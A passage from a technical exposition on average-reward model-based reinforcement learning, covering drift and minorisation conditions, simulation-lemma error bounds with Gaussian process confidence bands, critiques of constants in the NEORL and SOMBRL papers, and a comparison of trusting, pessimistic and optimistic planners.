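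Gaussian process noise provides this overlap. The dynamics and the policy are continuous, so the expected next states reachable from the small set all lie within some distance R of the origin. The next state is normally distributed around one of these points with standard deviation σ in each of d components. Sukhija and colleagues take ν to be a normal distribution centred on the origin with half the variance, σ²/2. Comparing the two densities shows that the condition holds with

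α = 2^(−d) · exp(−R²/σ²)

### How the conditions produce forgetting

Under a fixed policy, the machine is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. T. E. Harris proved in the 1950s that such a chain settles into a single stationary distribution if it keeps returning to a suitable small set. *Yet another look at Harris' ergodic theorem for Markov chains* (Hairer and Mattingly, 2008) gives a short proof with an explicit convergence rate.

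Their argument amounts to following two copies of the machine that start in different states x and y. It measures the distance between them as 0 if the states coincide and as 2 + θV(x) + θV(y) otherwise, where θ is a small weight. There are two cases:

- If V(x) + V(y) exceeds L, drift reduces the energy part of the distance. The requirement L > 2b/(1 − a) ensures that this reduction outweighs the 2b that the two copies together may gain.
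- If V(x) + V(y) is at most L, both copies are in the small set. With probability α both can take the same draw from ν, after which they coincide. This lowers the constant part of the distance from 2 to 2(1 − α) on average. The energies may rise meanwhile, adding at most 2θb. Setting θ = α₀/b for some α₀ smaller than α keeps this increase below the gain.

In both cases the expected distance shrinks by at least a factor ρ < 1 at each step, where

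ρ = max{ 1 − (α − α₀), (2 + Lθa₀)/(2 + Lθ) }

and a₀ is any number between a + 2b/L and 1.

The existence of an average reward and a bias follows quickly. The distributions of the state at successive steps get closer at rate ρ, so they converge, and the limit is the same for every starting state. This limit is the stationary distribution, and J is the mean reward under it. The expected reward after t steps differs from J by at most c · (1 + V(x)) · ρ^t for some constant c. Summing over all t gives

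|B(x)| ≤ c · (1 + V(x)) / (1 − ρ)

The bias is therefore finite at every state, but it may grow with energy. For x₊ = 0.9x + w with reward −x², the bias is −(x² − s²)/0.19, where s² is the long-run variance of x. This bias has infinite span. Hairer and Mattingly's theorem covers this example with V = x², a choice that *NEORL*'s continuity requirement rules out.

The small set has to be large enough for both copies of the chain to be in it at the same time. Hairer and Mattingly illustrate this with a chain that alternates between two states. If the small set contains just one of the states, the chain satisfies closely related versions of both conditions, but its distribution always depends on where it started. Its average reward exists, but the sum that defines B keeps oscillating.

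### From the true dynamics to every plausible model

A planner computes average rewards on models, so those models must also have a well-defined average and bias. Sukhija and colleagues show that both conditions carry over from f* to every function in the initial plausible set M_0, which contains f* with high probability. Two functions in the same band differ by at most its width, which is bounded when the kernel is bounded. Replacing f* with another plausible model therefore changes the expected energy at the next step by at most a constant. The factor a stays the same and b increases. The radius R also increases by a constant, so α becomes smaller but stays positive.

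*NEORL* plans only with models in M_0, so the resulting constants hold for all updates, but they can be absurd. One example has a single state variable, a kernel with variance 1, a norm bound of 1, noise of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance that the band fails. Before any data arrive, the band from Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem has a half-width of 1.28, and the formula gives an α below 10^(−71).

The crude formula only partly explains this. M_0 contains models in which the next state is close to 1 whenever the current state is positive and close to −1 whenever it is negative. Changing sign takes a disturbance of about ten standard deviations, which happens roughly once in 10^23 steps. Such a model is a two-state machine with tiny ε and δ, and its bias is enormous if the two sides have different rewards. Data from the relevant region soon exclude it from the plausible set, but *NEORL*'s constants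 come from M_0, so they do not improve with data.

### One stabilising policy

*NEORL* assumes that every policy the planner may choose satisfies the drift condition. Sukhija and colleagues weaken this to assuming that one stabilising policy exists, provided that inputs are bounded and f* is uniformly continuous. From the same state, any other policy can move the expected next state by only a limited amount, and so add only a limited amount of energy. It therefore satisfies the drift condition with the same V and a, and a larger b. Assuming bounded inputs is harmless because real motors have limited torque.

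The premise still rules out many machines. The result covers every bounded policy, including the one that always applies zero input, so a machine with one stabilising policy in this sense must also be stable in the same sense without any control. This excludes, for example, x₊ = 1.1x + u + w with inputs between −1 and 1. Once |x| exceeds 10, no allowed input can stop the expected state from growing, and Gaussian noise will eventually carry the state that far. No policy therefore satisfies the drift condition, even though a simple controller may hold the state near zero for a very long time.

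The drift condition alone also doesn't determine how quickly the system forgets its starting state. The system x₊ = 0.9x + u + w, with the same input limits and noise of 0.1, satisfies the condition under every policy. One allowed policy pushes right when x is positive and left when x is negative, with a steep but continuous switch near zero. The state then settles near 10 or −10, and the other side is more than 40 standard deviations away. A bias exists by the theorem, but if only the right side gives a reward, the bias differs too much between the two sides to be of practical use.

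### How large the constants are

The constants in the bias bound are poor even for well-behaved machines. For d = 4 state variables and R = 3σ, the formula gives α = 2^(−4) · exp(−9), or about 8 in a million. Since 1 − ρ is always smaller than α, the factor 1/(1 − ρ) in the bound is more than 129,000.

Tightening the algebra helps only a little. The proof would also work with 2^(−d/2) in place of 2^(−d), which raises α to about 31 in a million. If expected next states fill the whole ball of radius R, no choice of ν can raise α above about 190 in a million. Halving the noise while R stays the same reduces the original α to about 10^(−17), so the guarantee is much worse for a more precise machine.

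Qin and Hobert (2020), in *On the limitations of single-step drift and minorization in Markov chain convergence*, tested how much of this looseness is unavoidable, using the chain x₊ = x/2 + w in ten dimensions with noise variance 3/4 in each component. The true rate of forgetting is 0.5 per step. They applied a theorem for this kind of chain that is sharper than Hairer and Mattingly's, and after tuning its free parameters they got a bound of 0.99993. They then proved that no bound based only on the constants in their version of the drift and minorisation conditions can go below 0.922.

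The true value of 1/(1 − rate) is 2, the best conceivable value is about 13, and they obtained about 14,000. Hairer and Mattingly's theorem, with ‖x‖² as the energy and *NEORL*'s formula for α, gives more than 800,000.

Qin and Hobert attribute the gap to conflicting requirements on the small set. It has to be large enough that the chain spends much of its time there, but small enough that the next-state distributions from all its points overlap. In high dimensions the stationary distribution spreads out, and there may be no set that meets both requirements. *Wasserstein-based methods for convergence complexity analysis of MCMC with applications* (2018) shows that for one standard bound of this type, the computed rate approaches 1 exponentially fast as the dimension grows.

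Looking several steps ahead can greatly improve the bound. In the ten-dimensional example with the small set ‖x‖² ≤ 20, the largest possible α rises from about 0.00005 after one step to about 0.65 after five, because the expected states have moved closer together and the noise has accumulated. However, Qin and Hobert warn that conditions over several steps are usually impossible to establish when the transition law is complicated, as it is for a learned model under a nonlinear policy.

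Some systems have to be analysed over more than one step. *NEORL* assumes independent noise in every state variable, but disturbances to a pendulum might act only on its speed, with its new angle determined exactly by its old angle and speed. The possible next states from two different starting points may then lie on separate lines, so the distributions of the next state would not overlap after one step.

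Another option is to measure the distance between two copies of the system instead of asking whether they coincide. Two copies of x₊ = x/2 + w that receive the same noise halve their separation at every step, whatever σ is. If the reward changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance, the biases at states x and y differ by at most 2ℓ‖x − y‖. This gives a sensible constant without a minorisation condition. The approach fails where neighbouring states move apart, for example when a pendulum near upright could fall to either side.

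### Next states and increments

The drift condition requires almost no extra assumption if a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel models the next state itself. The norm bound C then limits the values of f*, and the initial band limits those of every function in M_0, so the expected next state lies in a fixed bounded region whatever the current state. The drift condition therefore holds with V = ‖x‖ for every policy, even with a = 0. *NEORL*'s energy condition then adds no restriction beyond its kernel assumption.

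In *Equilibrium distributions and stability analysis of Gaussian Process State Space Models*, Beckers and Hirche (2018) proved a related result for models that draw each next state from the Gaussian process's predictive distribution. With an RBF kernel, the expected squared size of the state stays bounded, and the state keeps returning to some region. *Stability of Gaussian Process State Space Models* (2018) likewise shows that every predicted path ends up in a bounded region when the model uses only the posterior mean.

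These are facts about the model, and both works conclude that such a model cannot learn unbounded behaviour. If the real machine's state grows without bound, as in x₊ = 1.1x + u + w, the model will still predict a stationary distribution and a finite average reward. The kernel assumption is false for that machine, so the confidence band's guarantee does not apply.

Practitioners often train the Gaussian process on increments, the differences between successive states. *Safe Policy Search with Gaussian Process Models* (2017) prefers increments because they make a prior mean of zero more natural. Deisenroth and colleagues point out that, far from the data, the predicted state then stays where it is instead of falling back to 0. This is usually a better guess about a physical machine, but it removes the automatic return to 0. If the predicted increment is zero everywhere, the state follows a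 random walk. Its variance grows by σ² at every step, and it has no stationary distribution.

*NEORL* allows f* to denote the increment, but bounded increments contradict its energy condition on an unbounded state space. If V is uniformly continuous, a bounded increment plus noise can lower V by only a limited amount on average. The drift condition requires an average decrease of at least (1 − a) · V(x) − b, which exceeds that limit when V(x) is large enough.

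Hairer and Mattingly's theorem does not require uniform continuity. With an energy function that grows exponentially, it can cover a machine that a bounded force pulls back towards the origin. But in this case the result for f* does not extend to every plausible model. Far from the data, a band around zero increment includes models in which the state moves outwards at every step, and those models have no finite long-run behaviour.

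The contradiction disappears if the state space is bounded, and Sukhija and colleagues note that four of their test problems, including the pendulum, stay within a bounded domain. Three others do not, and for those they rely on a cost that penalises distance from a target. This encourages good policies to stay close to the target, but a bad policy can still move far away. If the designer knows a rough stable linear model, x₊ = Ax with ‖A‖ < 1, a cleaner solution is to have the Gaussian process learn only the remainder. The remainder is bounded and the linear part pulls the state back, so every plausible model satisfies the drift condition under every policy.

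## From one-step model error to average-reward error

An exact identity relates the error in average reward to the model's one-step error and the bias function. Combining this identity with the confidence band gives a bound on the average-reward error.

### An exact identity

Fix a policy π, a model f and the true dynamics f*. To keep the formulas short, write f(x) for f(x, π(x)), and treat f* and r in the same way. Let B* be the bias function of π under the true dynamics. The Bellman equation rearranges to

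r(x) − J(π, f*) = B*(x) − E[B*(f*(x) + w)]

This holds at every state x, including states that the policy would reach only on the model. Now run π on the model for a long time and average both sides over the states of that run. The left side becomes J(π, f) − J(π, f*). On the right, the average of B*(x) equals the average of B* at the next state, because every state after the first is the next state of the one before it. The first and last states leave a remainder, but it vanishes after division by the length of the run. The run takes place on the model, so its next state is f(x) + w. Therefore

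J(π, f) − J(π, f*) = average, over the states x that π visits on f, of { E[B*(f(x) + w)] − E[B*(f*(x) + w)] }

Each term compares two next states from the same x, one under the model and one under the true dynamics. B* gives the resulting difference in all later reward. The identity is exact and requires only that both average rewards exist and that B* has a finite mean along the model's path.

This is a simulation lemma in exact form. Sukhija and colleagues trace the name to Kearns and Singh (2002). In *SOMBRL*, they derive their version from a lemma that compares two policies on the same dynamics, but they keep the policy fixed and change the dynamics.

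The identity explains why, in the table for the two-state machine, the error of a model without failures was always ε times the bias difference S. In that model the machine works at every step. Under the true dynamics it would fail with probability ε at each step, and each failure would lower the bias by S, so the bracketed term averages εS.

The terms can be positive or negative, so errors in different parts of the state space can cancel. If a model overestimates the value of the next state on one half of the path and underestimates it equally on the other half, its predicted average reward is correct. Such cancellation is unreliable because planners tend to choose policies whose average reward the model overestimates. The bounds below therefore use absolute values and ignore cancellation.

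### Which path, and whose bias

The same derivation works with f and f* exchanged. If B_f is the bias function of π under the model, then

J(π, f) − J(π, f*) = average, over the states x that π visits on f*, of { E[B_f(f(x) + w)] − E[B_f(f*(x) + w)] }

Both versions give an error of 0.119 for the crude pendulum, where the modeled chance of a fall is 1 percent and the true chance is 2 percent. On the model's path, the rod is upright 83.3 percent of the time and the true bias difference is 1/(0.02 + 0.05) = 14.3, so the error is 0.833 · 0.01 · 14.3 = 0.119. On the real path, the rod is upright 71.4 percent of the time and the model's bias difference is 16.7, so the error is 0.714 · 0.01 · 16.7 = 0.119.

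Before deployment, a designer using the model-path version can simulate the path but does not know B*. In the mirrored version, the designer can compute B_f but has not yet seen the real path. Both versions also contain the unknown f*, so neither can be evaluated exactly in advance. The model-path version still leads to a computable bound, in which the confidence band replaces the unknown one-step error and a constant that covers every plausible bias function replaces B*. The bound then depends on the model's uncertainty along the simulated path.

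The real-path version is useful after a run, when the designer can evaluate σ_n at the recorded states. Sukhija and colleagues use it in *NEORL* to analyse reward lost during learning.

### A scalar system

All the quantities can be written explicitly for a system with one state variable. Let x₊ = ρx + w, where ρ already includes the effect of the policy and w has standard deviation 1, and let the cost be x². If |ρ| < 1, the long-run variance s² satisfies s² = ρ²s² + 1, so the average cost is 1/(1 − ρ²).

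Suppose the true coefficient is ρ* and the model has ρ. The bias function for cost under the true dynamics is (x² − s*²)/(1 − ρ*²), where s*² is the true long-run variance. From state x, the model's expected next squared state exceeds the true one by (ρ² − ρ*²)x². Dividing by 1 − ρ*² gives the difference in bias. Averaging over the model's path replaces x² by 1/(1 − ρ²), and the result is

(ρ² − ρ*²) / ((1 − ρ*²)(1 − ρ²))

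This equals the difference between the two average costs, 1/(1 − ρ²) − 1/(1 − ρ*²), consistent with the identity. The table compares two models that are both wrong by 0.05.

| Quantity | ρ* = 0.5, ρ = 0.55 | ρ* = 0.9, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| True average cost | 1.33 | 5.26 |
| Model's average cost | 1.43 | 10.26 |
| Error in average cost | 0.10 | 4.99 |
| ρ² − ρ*² | 0.0525 | 0.0925 |
| Bias per unit of squared state | 1.33 | 5.26 |
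| Mean squared state on the model's path | 1.43 | 10.26 |

The same error in the coefficient has about 50 times as large an effect in the slower system. A factor of 1.8 comes from the larger change in ρ² and a factor of 3.9 from the true system's longer memory. The remaining factor of 7.2 arises because the model's state moves further from zero, where an error in the slope matters more.

The slower system is also easier to learn, though not by enough to compensate, because its larger states give more information about the slope. With a confidence multiplier of 4.5, determining the slope to within 0.05 takes about 1,500 steps of data when ρ* is 0.9 and about 6,100 when ρ* is 0.5.

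A bound on the error has to use the worst bias function among all plausible dynamics, because an estimate that substitutes the model's own bias function for the unknown B* can be too small. For a model with ρ = 0.9 and a true coefficient of 0.95, this estimate is 0.0925 · 5.26 · 5.26 = 2.56, but the true error is 4.99 because disturbances last longer in the real system than in the model. If the plausible band is ρ = 0.9 ± 0.05, the true average cost can lie anywhere between 3.60 and 10.26. If the model has ρ = 0.95 and the band is equally wide, the band reaches ρ = 1, where the average cost is infinite, so no finite bound exists.

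A Gaussian process represents this system with the linear kernel k(x, x′) = xx′. Since k(x, x) = x² is unbounded, the example violates *NEORL*'s assumption of a bounded kernel, although Sukhija and colleagues include the linear kernel in their table of information-gain rates. The identity still holds, but theorems that assume a bounded kernel do not apply unless the state stays in a bounded region.

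### Two Gaussians with shifted means

For a general machine, B* has no formula, so we use the process noise to bound the one-step difference. The next state is normally distributed around f(x) under the model and around f*(x) under the true dynamics, with the same standard deviation σ in every component. If f(x) and f*(x) are close, the two distributions overlap almost completely, so any function has nearly the same mean under both.

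Let p and p* be the two densities, let Δ = f(x) − f*(x), and let g be any function with a finite mean under p and a finite variance under p*. Write D for the difference E_p[g] − E_{p*}[g]. Subtracting the constant E_{p*}[g] from g does not change D, so

D = ∫ (g − E_{p*}[g]) · (p/p* − 1) · p*

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the integral of a product by the product of two root-mean-square sizes. This gives

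D² ≤ Var_{p*}(g) · χ², with χ² = ∫ (p − p*)²/p* = exp(‖Δ‖²/σ²) − 1

The number χ² is the chi-squared distance between the two distributions. For small shifts, its square root is close to ‖Δ‖/σ, the size of the model error in units of the noise. For large shifts, the square root grows much faster than ‖Δ‖/σ and reaches about 90 at ‖Δ‖ = 3σ.

A rearrangement removes the explosion. Let q² be the mean of (g − E_{p*}[g])² under p. Exchanging p and p* in the inequality above gives D² ≤ Var_p(g) · χ², provided that q is finite. Since q² = Var_p(g) + D², substituting q² − D² for the variance and solving for D² gives

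|D| ≤ q · √(1 − exp(−‖Δ‖²/σ²)) ≤ q · min{ ‖Δ‖/σ, 1 }

The factor never exceeds 1, and for small errors it is proportional to the error.

*Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) uses an inequality of this form to analyse episodic learning with the same kind of dynamics and noise. Its formula for the chi-squared distance has ‖Δ‖²/(2σ²) in the exponent, but the proof ends with the correct ‖Δ‖²/σ². The step bounding √χ² by min{‖Δ‖/σ, 1} therefore fails as written. At ‖Δ‖ = σ/2 the bound is 0.5, but the correct value of √χ² is 0.53, whereas the misprinted formula gives 0.36.

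*NEORL* and *SOMBRL* both rely on this step. The conclusion still holds in *NEORL* because Sukhija and colleagues subtract the mean of the bias under one Gaussian and measure its size under the other, which is exactly the case the rearrangement above covers. It also holds for nonnegative functions, such as the total rewards in *SOMBRL*'s finite-horizon analysis, though the proof is slightly different.

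### Inserting the confidence band

In the model-path version, g is B*. The number q then depends on x. It measures how widely the bias varies over the next states that the model considers likely from x, relative to its mean under the true dynamics. The identity and the shift inequality together give

|J(π, f) − J(π, f*)| ≤ average, over the states x that π visits on f, of q(x) · min{ ‖f(x) − f*(x)‖/σ, 1 }

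On the scalar system, this bound is close to the actual error. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz again to separate q from the model error gives a bound of 5.44 for the slower system, where the actual error is 4.99, and 0.155 for the faster system, where the actual error is 0.10. The method therefore adds little looseness when the designer knows the bias function and the one-step error exactly. In practice the designer has to bound both, and nearly all the looseness comes from those bounds.

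The confidence band supplies the one-step error. If f and f* both lie in the plausible set M_n, each component of f(x) is within 2β_n posterior standard deviations of the same component of f*(x), so

‖f(x) − f*(x)‖ ≤ 2β_n ‖σ_n(x)‖

If the model is the posterior mean itself, the factor 2 is unnecessary. Suppose further that q(x) is at most some number q_max at every state. Dropping the cap at 1 then gives

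|J(π, f) − J(π, f*)| ≤ λ_n · Σ_n(π, f), with λ_n = 2β_n q_max/σ

Here Σ_n(π, f) is the path uncertainty, the long-run average of ‖σ_n‖ along the path that π follows on f. Sukhija and colleagues state this result as Lemma B.11 of *SOMBRL*, with a different formula for the conversion constant λ_n. The result holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all updates, all policies and every model that lies in both M_n and M_0. The mirrored version has Σ_n(π, f*) on the right-hand side.

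The lemma can also convert one path uncertainty into the other. The size of σ_n is a known function of state and input, so it can take the place of the reward. The lemma then bounds the difference between Σ_n(π, f) and Σ_n(π, f*), and it follows that

Σ_n(π, f*) ≤ (1 + λ_n) · Σ_n(π, f)

provided that λ_n is large enough for this substitute reward as well. A policy that stays in well-known territory on the model therefore also does so on the real machine, up to this factor. When λ_n is large the guarantee is weak.

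Dropping the cap simplifies the formula but can make its value much larger. For example, σ_n is about 0.80 at one length-scale from a single record with noise σ = 0.1. If β_n is 4.5, then 2β_nσ_n/σ is 72, while the cap would have limited it to 1. The cap makes no difference in well-explored places, but these need many records. After N records at the same input, σ_n is about σ/√N, so 2β_nσ_n/σ is about 9/√N, which falls below 1 only after 81 records.

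The size of the bias raises the requirement much further. In the crude pendulum, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the bias has a span of 16.7. If the designer knows only the span, q_max has to be 16.7, and an error bound of 0.1 requires more than two million records' worth of information at every point of the path. The actual spread is much smaller, because a single step rarely changes whether the rod is up. The root-mean-square value of q is about 2.1, which reduces the requirement to about 36,000 records' worth. Nearby inputs share information through the kernel, so the controller does not need this many separate records for every point.

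### Root-mean-square and plain averages

*NEORL* and *SOMBRL* combine q and σ_n in different ways. In *NEORL*, Sukhija and colleagues apply Cauchy–Schwarz a second time, across the steps of the run. For a fixed policy in the long run, their argument gives

|J(π, f) − J(π, f*)| ≤ (2β_n/σ) · √(average of q²) · √(average of ‖σ_n‖²)

This is the root-mean-square form. Lemma B.11 uses the plain average of ‖σ_n‖ instead, which is never larger than the root-mean-square and can be much smaller. If ‖σ_n‖ is 0.01 on 99 percent of steps and 1 on the rest, the plain average is about 0.02 and the root-mean-square is about 0.10. The plain average is also convenient for planning, because the planner can add λ_n‖σ_n‖ to the reward at each step.

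The root-mean-square form requires only that the average of q² be finite, but the plain-average form, with one constant for all updates, requires a single limit on q that holds at every state. The bias itself can be unbounded, because this condition restricts only how much the bias varies among the possible next states from any one x.

Lemma B.11 therefore does not follow from its published proof. For the last step, Sukhija and colleagues refer to the derivation in *NEORL*, which bounds only averages of squared quantities along the run. The assumptions can supply the missing step when the Gaussian process models the next state itself with a bounded kernel. Every plausible model then maps all states into the same bounded region, up to noise. The bias may still grow without limit far from this region, but the next state is rarely there, so q has a common bound. A bounded state space with a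 bounded bias is also enough.

For linear dynamics, or for a Gaussian process that models increments on an unbounded space, the plain-average form can fail. Take the true system x₊ = 0.9x + w with cost x². Suppose that the model is exact for |x| ≤ R, where the controller has data, and that beyond R its expected next state is too far from zero by a small amount ε. From a state beyond R, the difference in bias is

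((0.9|x| + ε)² − (0.9|x|)²)/0.19 > 9.4 · R · ε

The error in average cost is therefore more than 9.4R times the average one-step error. This ratio grows as data accumulate and R increases, so no fixed multiple of β_n can serve as λ_n for every update. The root-mean-square form avoids this problem because states beyond R become rare much faster than R grows.

The quadratic cost in this example violates *NEORL*'s energy condition, but q can grow with |x| even when the condition holds. This happens with a cost that jumps between 0 and |x| on neighbouring strips of the state space. With a cost of |x|, which also satisfies the condition, the bias has a nearly constant slope far from zero, and q stays bounded.

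The average of q² is finite under *NEORL*'s assumptions because the bias grows no faster than the energy V, and V has a finite second moment. For a single policy, the drift condition with constants a and b gives

E[V] ≤ b/(1 − a) and E[V²] ≤ (2ab · E[V] + b² + c)/(1 − a²)

where c depends only on the noise. For x₊ = 0.9x + w with unit noise and V = |x|, this puts the root-mean-square state at no more than 8.9. The true value is 2.3. A factor of four is mild by the standards of this theory, and most of the excess in the final constant comes from the rate at which the proof lets the machine forget its starting state.

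Kakade and colleagues use the same idea for a fixed horizon. Their theorem requires only that the total cost from the initial state have a bounded second moment under every policy. The costs themselves can be unbounded, so the theorem covers linear systems with quadratic cost.

### The constants as published

*SOMBRL* takes the constant in Lemma B.11 from *NEORL*, where it is called D_4. It is a poor choice for anyone who wants a number. In the notation used here, λ_n is β_n times

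C′ · (1 + √d) · (1/σ) · (bound on the size of the bias)

where d is the number of state variables.

The factor C′ does not belong in the lemma. Sukhija and colleagues need it in *NEORL* to bound the sum of σ_n² over a whole learning run by the information gain, but a bound for one policy and one model involves no such sum. C′ is also large. Their formula gives about 9,500 for four state variables, noise of 0.1, a kernel variance of 1 and at least one step between updates.

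The componentwise argument above shows that the factor 1 + √d could be replaced by 2. For the largest system in *NEORL*'s experiments, a simulated soft arm with 58 state variables, 1 + √d is 8.6. *SOMBRL*'s finite-horizon lemma compares f* with the posterior mean, so a factor of 1 would be enough there.

D_4 also depends on the initial state x_0. This makes sense for a learning run of limited length but not for long-run averages, which do not depend on x_0. In *NEORL*'s formula, D_4 grows as the drift factor, called a here, approaches 1. This is expected, since a system with a near 1 returns slowly from extreme states. Sukhija and colleagues instead describe D_4 as growing with the inverse of a.

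Two smaller errors concern σ_n. Lemma B.11 multiplies σ_n by the confidence multiplier from the previous update, but the band is valid only when both come from the same update. The finite-horizon lemma bounds ‖σ_n‖ by the kernel's variance limit, but when σ_n has d components, the correct bound is the square root of d times that limit. For four state variables and a kernel variance of 1, the correct bound is 2, not 1.

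None of these corrections changes the form of the result. In their experiments, Sukhija and colleagues treat λ_n as a parameter to tune instead of using its theoretical value.

### Horizons, discounting and forgetting

The same method gives bounds for other objectives. For total reward over T steps, the future reward from the next state replaces the bias. If each reward lies between 0 and R_max, two states can differ in future reward by at most R_max · T. In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija and colleagues therefore multiply the total of ‖σ_n‖ over the run by a factor λ_n proportional to T. With discounting, future reward is at most R_max/(1 − γ), and their λ_n is proportional to γ/(1 − γ).

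These constants cover the worst case, in which a single disturbance changes every later reward from its maximum to its minimum. The effect is much smaller in a machine whose starting state gradually stops affecting its rewards. The table gives the general limit for rewards between 0 and 1, then the actual difference in future reward between the good and bad states for the crude pendulum and for the slow two-state machine with ε = δ = 0.001.

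| Objective | General limit | Crude pendulum | Slow machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 200 steps | 200 | 16.7 | 165 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 14.4 | 83 |
| Average reward | None | 16.7 | 500 |

For the pendulum, extending the horizon from 200 to 2,000 steps raises the general limit tenfold but leaves the actual difference at 16.7. The later steps add almost nothing to the difference because the effect of the starting state has already faded. The average-reward bound therefore replaces the horizon with the forgetting time, which is 1/(1 − ρ) when the effect of the starting state shrinks by a factor of ρ each step.

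The designer chooses T or γ and therefore knows the general limit in advance, even for a machine that never forgets. But the forgetting time depends on the machine and the policy, so the designer has to assume or prove a limit on it. For the slow machine, the average-reward constant is three times that of the 200-step problem, because a disturbance to this machine affects rewards for hundreds of steps after a 200-step run would have ended.

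A different kind of analysis compares trajectories instead of distributions. It starts two copies of the machine in the same state and gives them the same noise, but one follows f and the other f*. If the dynamics under the policy stretch distances by at most a factor L per step, an early model error of size e can grow to e · L^t after t steps. The effects add up to at most 10e when L = 0.9, but to about 350,000e over 200 steps when L = 1.05. When L is above 1, the constant multiplying e therefore grows exponentially with the horizon. Sukhija and colleagues report that for sub-Gaussian noise their regret bound removes a factor Γ_N^T, where Γ_N is the information gain over N episodes, from an earlier bound by Curi and colleagues. The information gain can appear in such a factor because the steepness of a function inside the band depends partly on the band's width, which grows with β_n.

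The exponential comes from bounding the growth of distances at every step, and a bound can use Lipschitz constants without doing this. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, Osband and Van Roy (2014) study episodic learning and assume a Lipschitz constant K directly for future value. Moving the mean of the next state by a distance ‖Δ‖ then changes the expected future reward by at most K‖Δ‖. Their regret bound multiplies the error of the transition model by the expected value of K, so a long horizon worsens the bound only if it makes K large. For linear systems with quadratic reward and states of size at most C, they show that K is at most 2C times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that defines the optimal value function. The corresponding slope in the scalar system, for states up to 10, is 2 · 10/(1 − ρ²), which is about 27 for ρ = 0.5 and 105 for ρ = 0.9.

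The noise level determines which kind of bound is better. λ_n contains 1/σ, so halving the noise doubles λ_n even if the bias stays the same, whereas K‖Δ‖ does not depend on σ. In principle, the shift inequality should be almost as tight as K‖Δ‖ for a smooth bias, because with less noise the bias varies less among the possible next states, and q shrinks along with σ. The published constants lose this advantage because they replace q with a bound on the overall size of the bias.

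Unlike a Lipschitz constant, the shift inequality also works for a pendulum that might fall to either side, because noise blurs the boundary between the two outcomes. But the inequality requires noise in every direction in which the model can be wrong. If disturbances act only on the pendulum's speed and the model is wrong about its next angle, the inequality gives no bound better than the cap of 1.

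## Three ways to plan with an uncertain model: trust it, assume the worst, assume the best

The bound λ_nΣ_n limits the error in one policy's predicted reward. A planner uses such predictions to choose among many policies, and the main concern is how much reward it loses by choosing the wrong one. If π* is the best policy on the true dynamics f* and π̂ is the policy the planner picks, the loss is J(π*, f*) − J(π̂, f*).

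The planner's loss can be very different from the model's prediction error. If a model underestimates every policy's average reward by 0.2, it still ranks the policies correctly and the planner loses nothing. But a model that predicts every policy's reward correctly except one can cause a large loss if it overestimates that one enough to rank it first.

Let μ be the model's mean prediction of the dynamics. Adding and subtracting the predicted rewards splits the loss into three parts:

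loss = [J(π*, f*) − J(π*, μ)] + [J(π*, μ) − J(π̂, μ)] + [J(π̂, μ) − J(π̂, f*)]

The first bracket is how much the model underestimates the best policy's average reward, and the last is how much it overestimates the chosen policy's. The middle bracket depends on how the planner chooses a policy.

### Why planners pick flattering errors

Suppose ten policies are each worth 0.80, and the model's predictions for them have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. An eleventh policy is worth 0.85, and the model predicts its value exactly. A planner that picks the policy with the highest prediction chooses one of the ten inferior policies 82 percent of the time. With a hundred inferior policies, it almost always chooses one of them, and the highest of their predictions averages about 0.93. Each prediction is unbiased, but picking the highest one favors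 policies that the model overestimates.

Real policies share parts of their paths, so their errors are correlated and the effect is weaker than in this example. But a planner that adjusts a policy by gradient searches far more than a hundred candidates. In *MOPO*, a method for learning from a fixed set of records, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) point out that such a planner may exploit regions where the model is inaccurate. Because the data are fixed, the planner can't correct the mistake with later experience.

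Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, saw this happen with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. They trained five neural networks on recorded walking data and measured model uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. During planning, they subtracted a multiple of this uncertainty from the reward. With a multiplier of 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards on the model but failed on the real dynamics, where the robot often collided with things or could not walk. With a multiplier of 2 or more, the policies were too cautious.

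### Three rules and their losses

The error bound holds for all policies at once, so it also covers a policy that the planner chose because the model overestimated its reward. From here on, λ and Σ stand for λ_n and Σ_n.

The simplest rule is to trust the mean model and maximise J(π, μ). The middle bracket is then at most zero, and the error bound limits the other two:

loss ≤ λΣ(π*, μ) + λΣ(π̂, μ)

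A pessimistic planner maximises J(π, μ) − λΣ(π, μ), which is a lower bound on the reward that π will really earn. Applying the error bound to π̂, then the planner's choice, then the error bound to π* gives

J(π̂, f*) ≥ J(π̂, μ) − λΣ(π̂, μ) ≥ J(π*, μ) − λΣ(π*, μ) ≥ J(π*, f*) − 2λΣ(π*, μ)

The loss is therefore at most 2λΣ(π*, μ). The bound does not include the uncertainty of the chosen policy, because the penalty already accounts for it.

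An optimistic planner maximises J(π, μ) + λΣ(π, μ), an upper bound on the real reward. The same three steps in the other direction give

J(π*, f*) ≤ J(π*, μ) + λΣ(π*, μ) ≤ J(π̂, μ) + λΣ(π̂, μ) ≤ J(π̂, f*) + 2λΣ(π̂, μ)

Now the loss is at most 2λΣ(π̂, μ), and the uncertainty of the best policy has dropped out.

All three bounds measure uncertainty along paths on the model. Converting that uncertainty from the model to the real machine can multiply it by up to 1 + λ, so the factor 2λ in the last two bounds becomes 2λ + λ². Sukhija and colleagues prove the optimistic version of this for tasks with a fixed horizon. For the crude pendulum with a noise level of 0.1, the figures used earlier (a confidence multiplier of 4.5 and a typical bias spread of 2.1) give λ = 189, which makes 2λ equal to 378 and 2λ + λ² about 36,000. Even on the model's path, 2λΣ is below 1, the whole range of the reward,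 only if the average model uncertainty is below 0.0026, so the bounds are more useful for comparing the rules than for predicting a loss.

### Fixed data and continued learning

The following made-up example has three policies. The error bound is λΣ for each policy, and every true value lies within it.

| Policy | Predicted reward | Error bound | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
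| Bold | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Untried | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

The trusting planner picks Bold, which has the highest prediction, and loses 0.38. The pessimistic planner compares the worst-case values, 0.68, 0.50 and 0.25, picks Steady and loses 0.21. The optimistic planner compares the best-case values, 0.72, 1.00 and 0.95, and also picks Bold.

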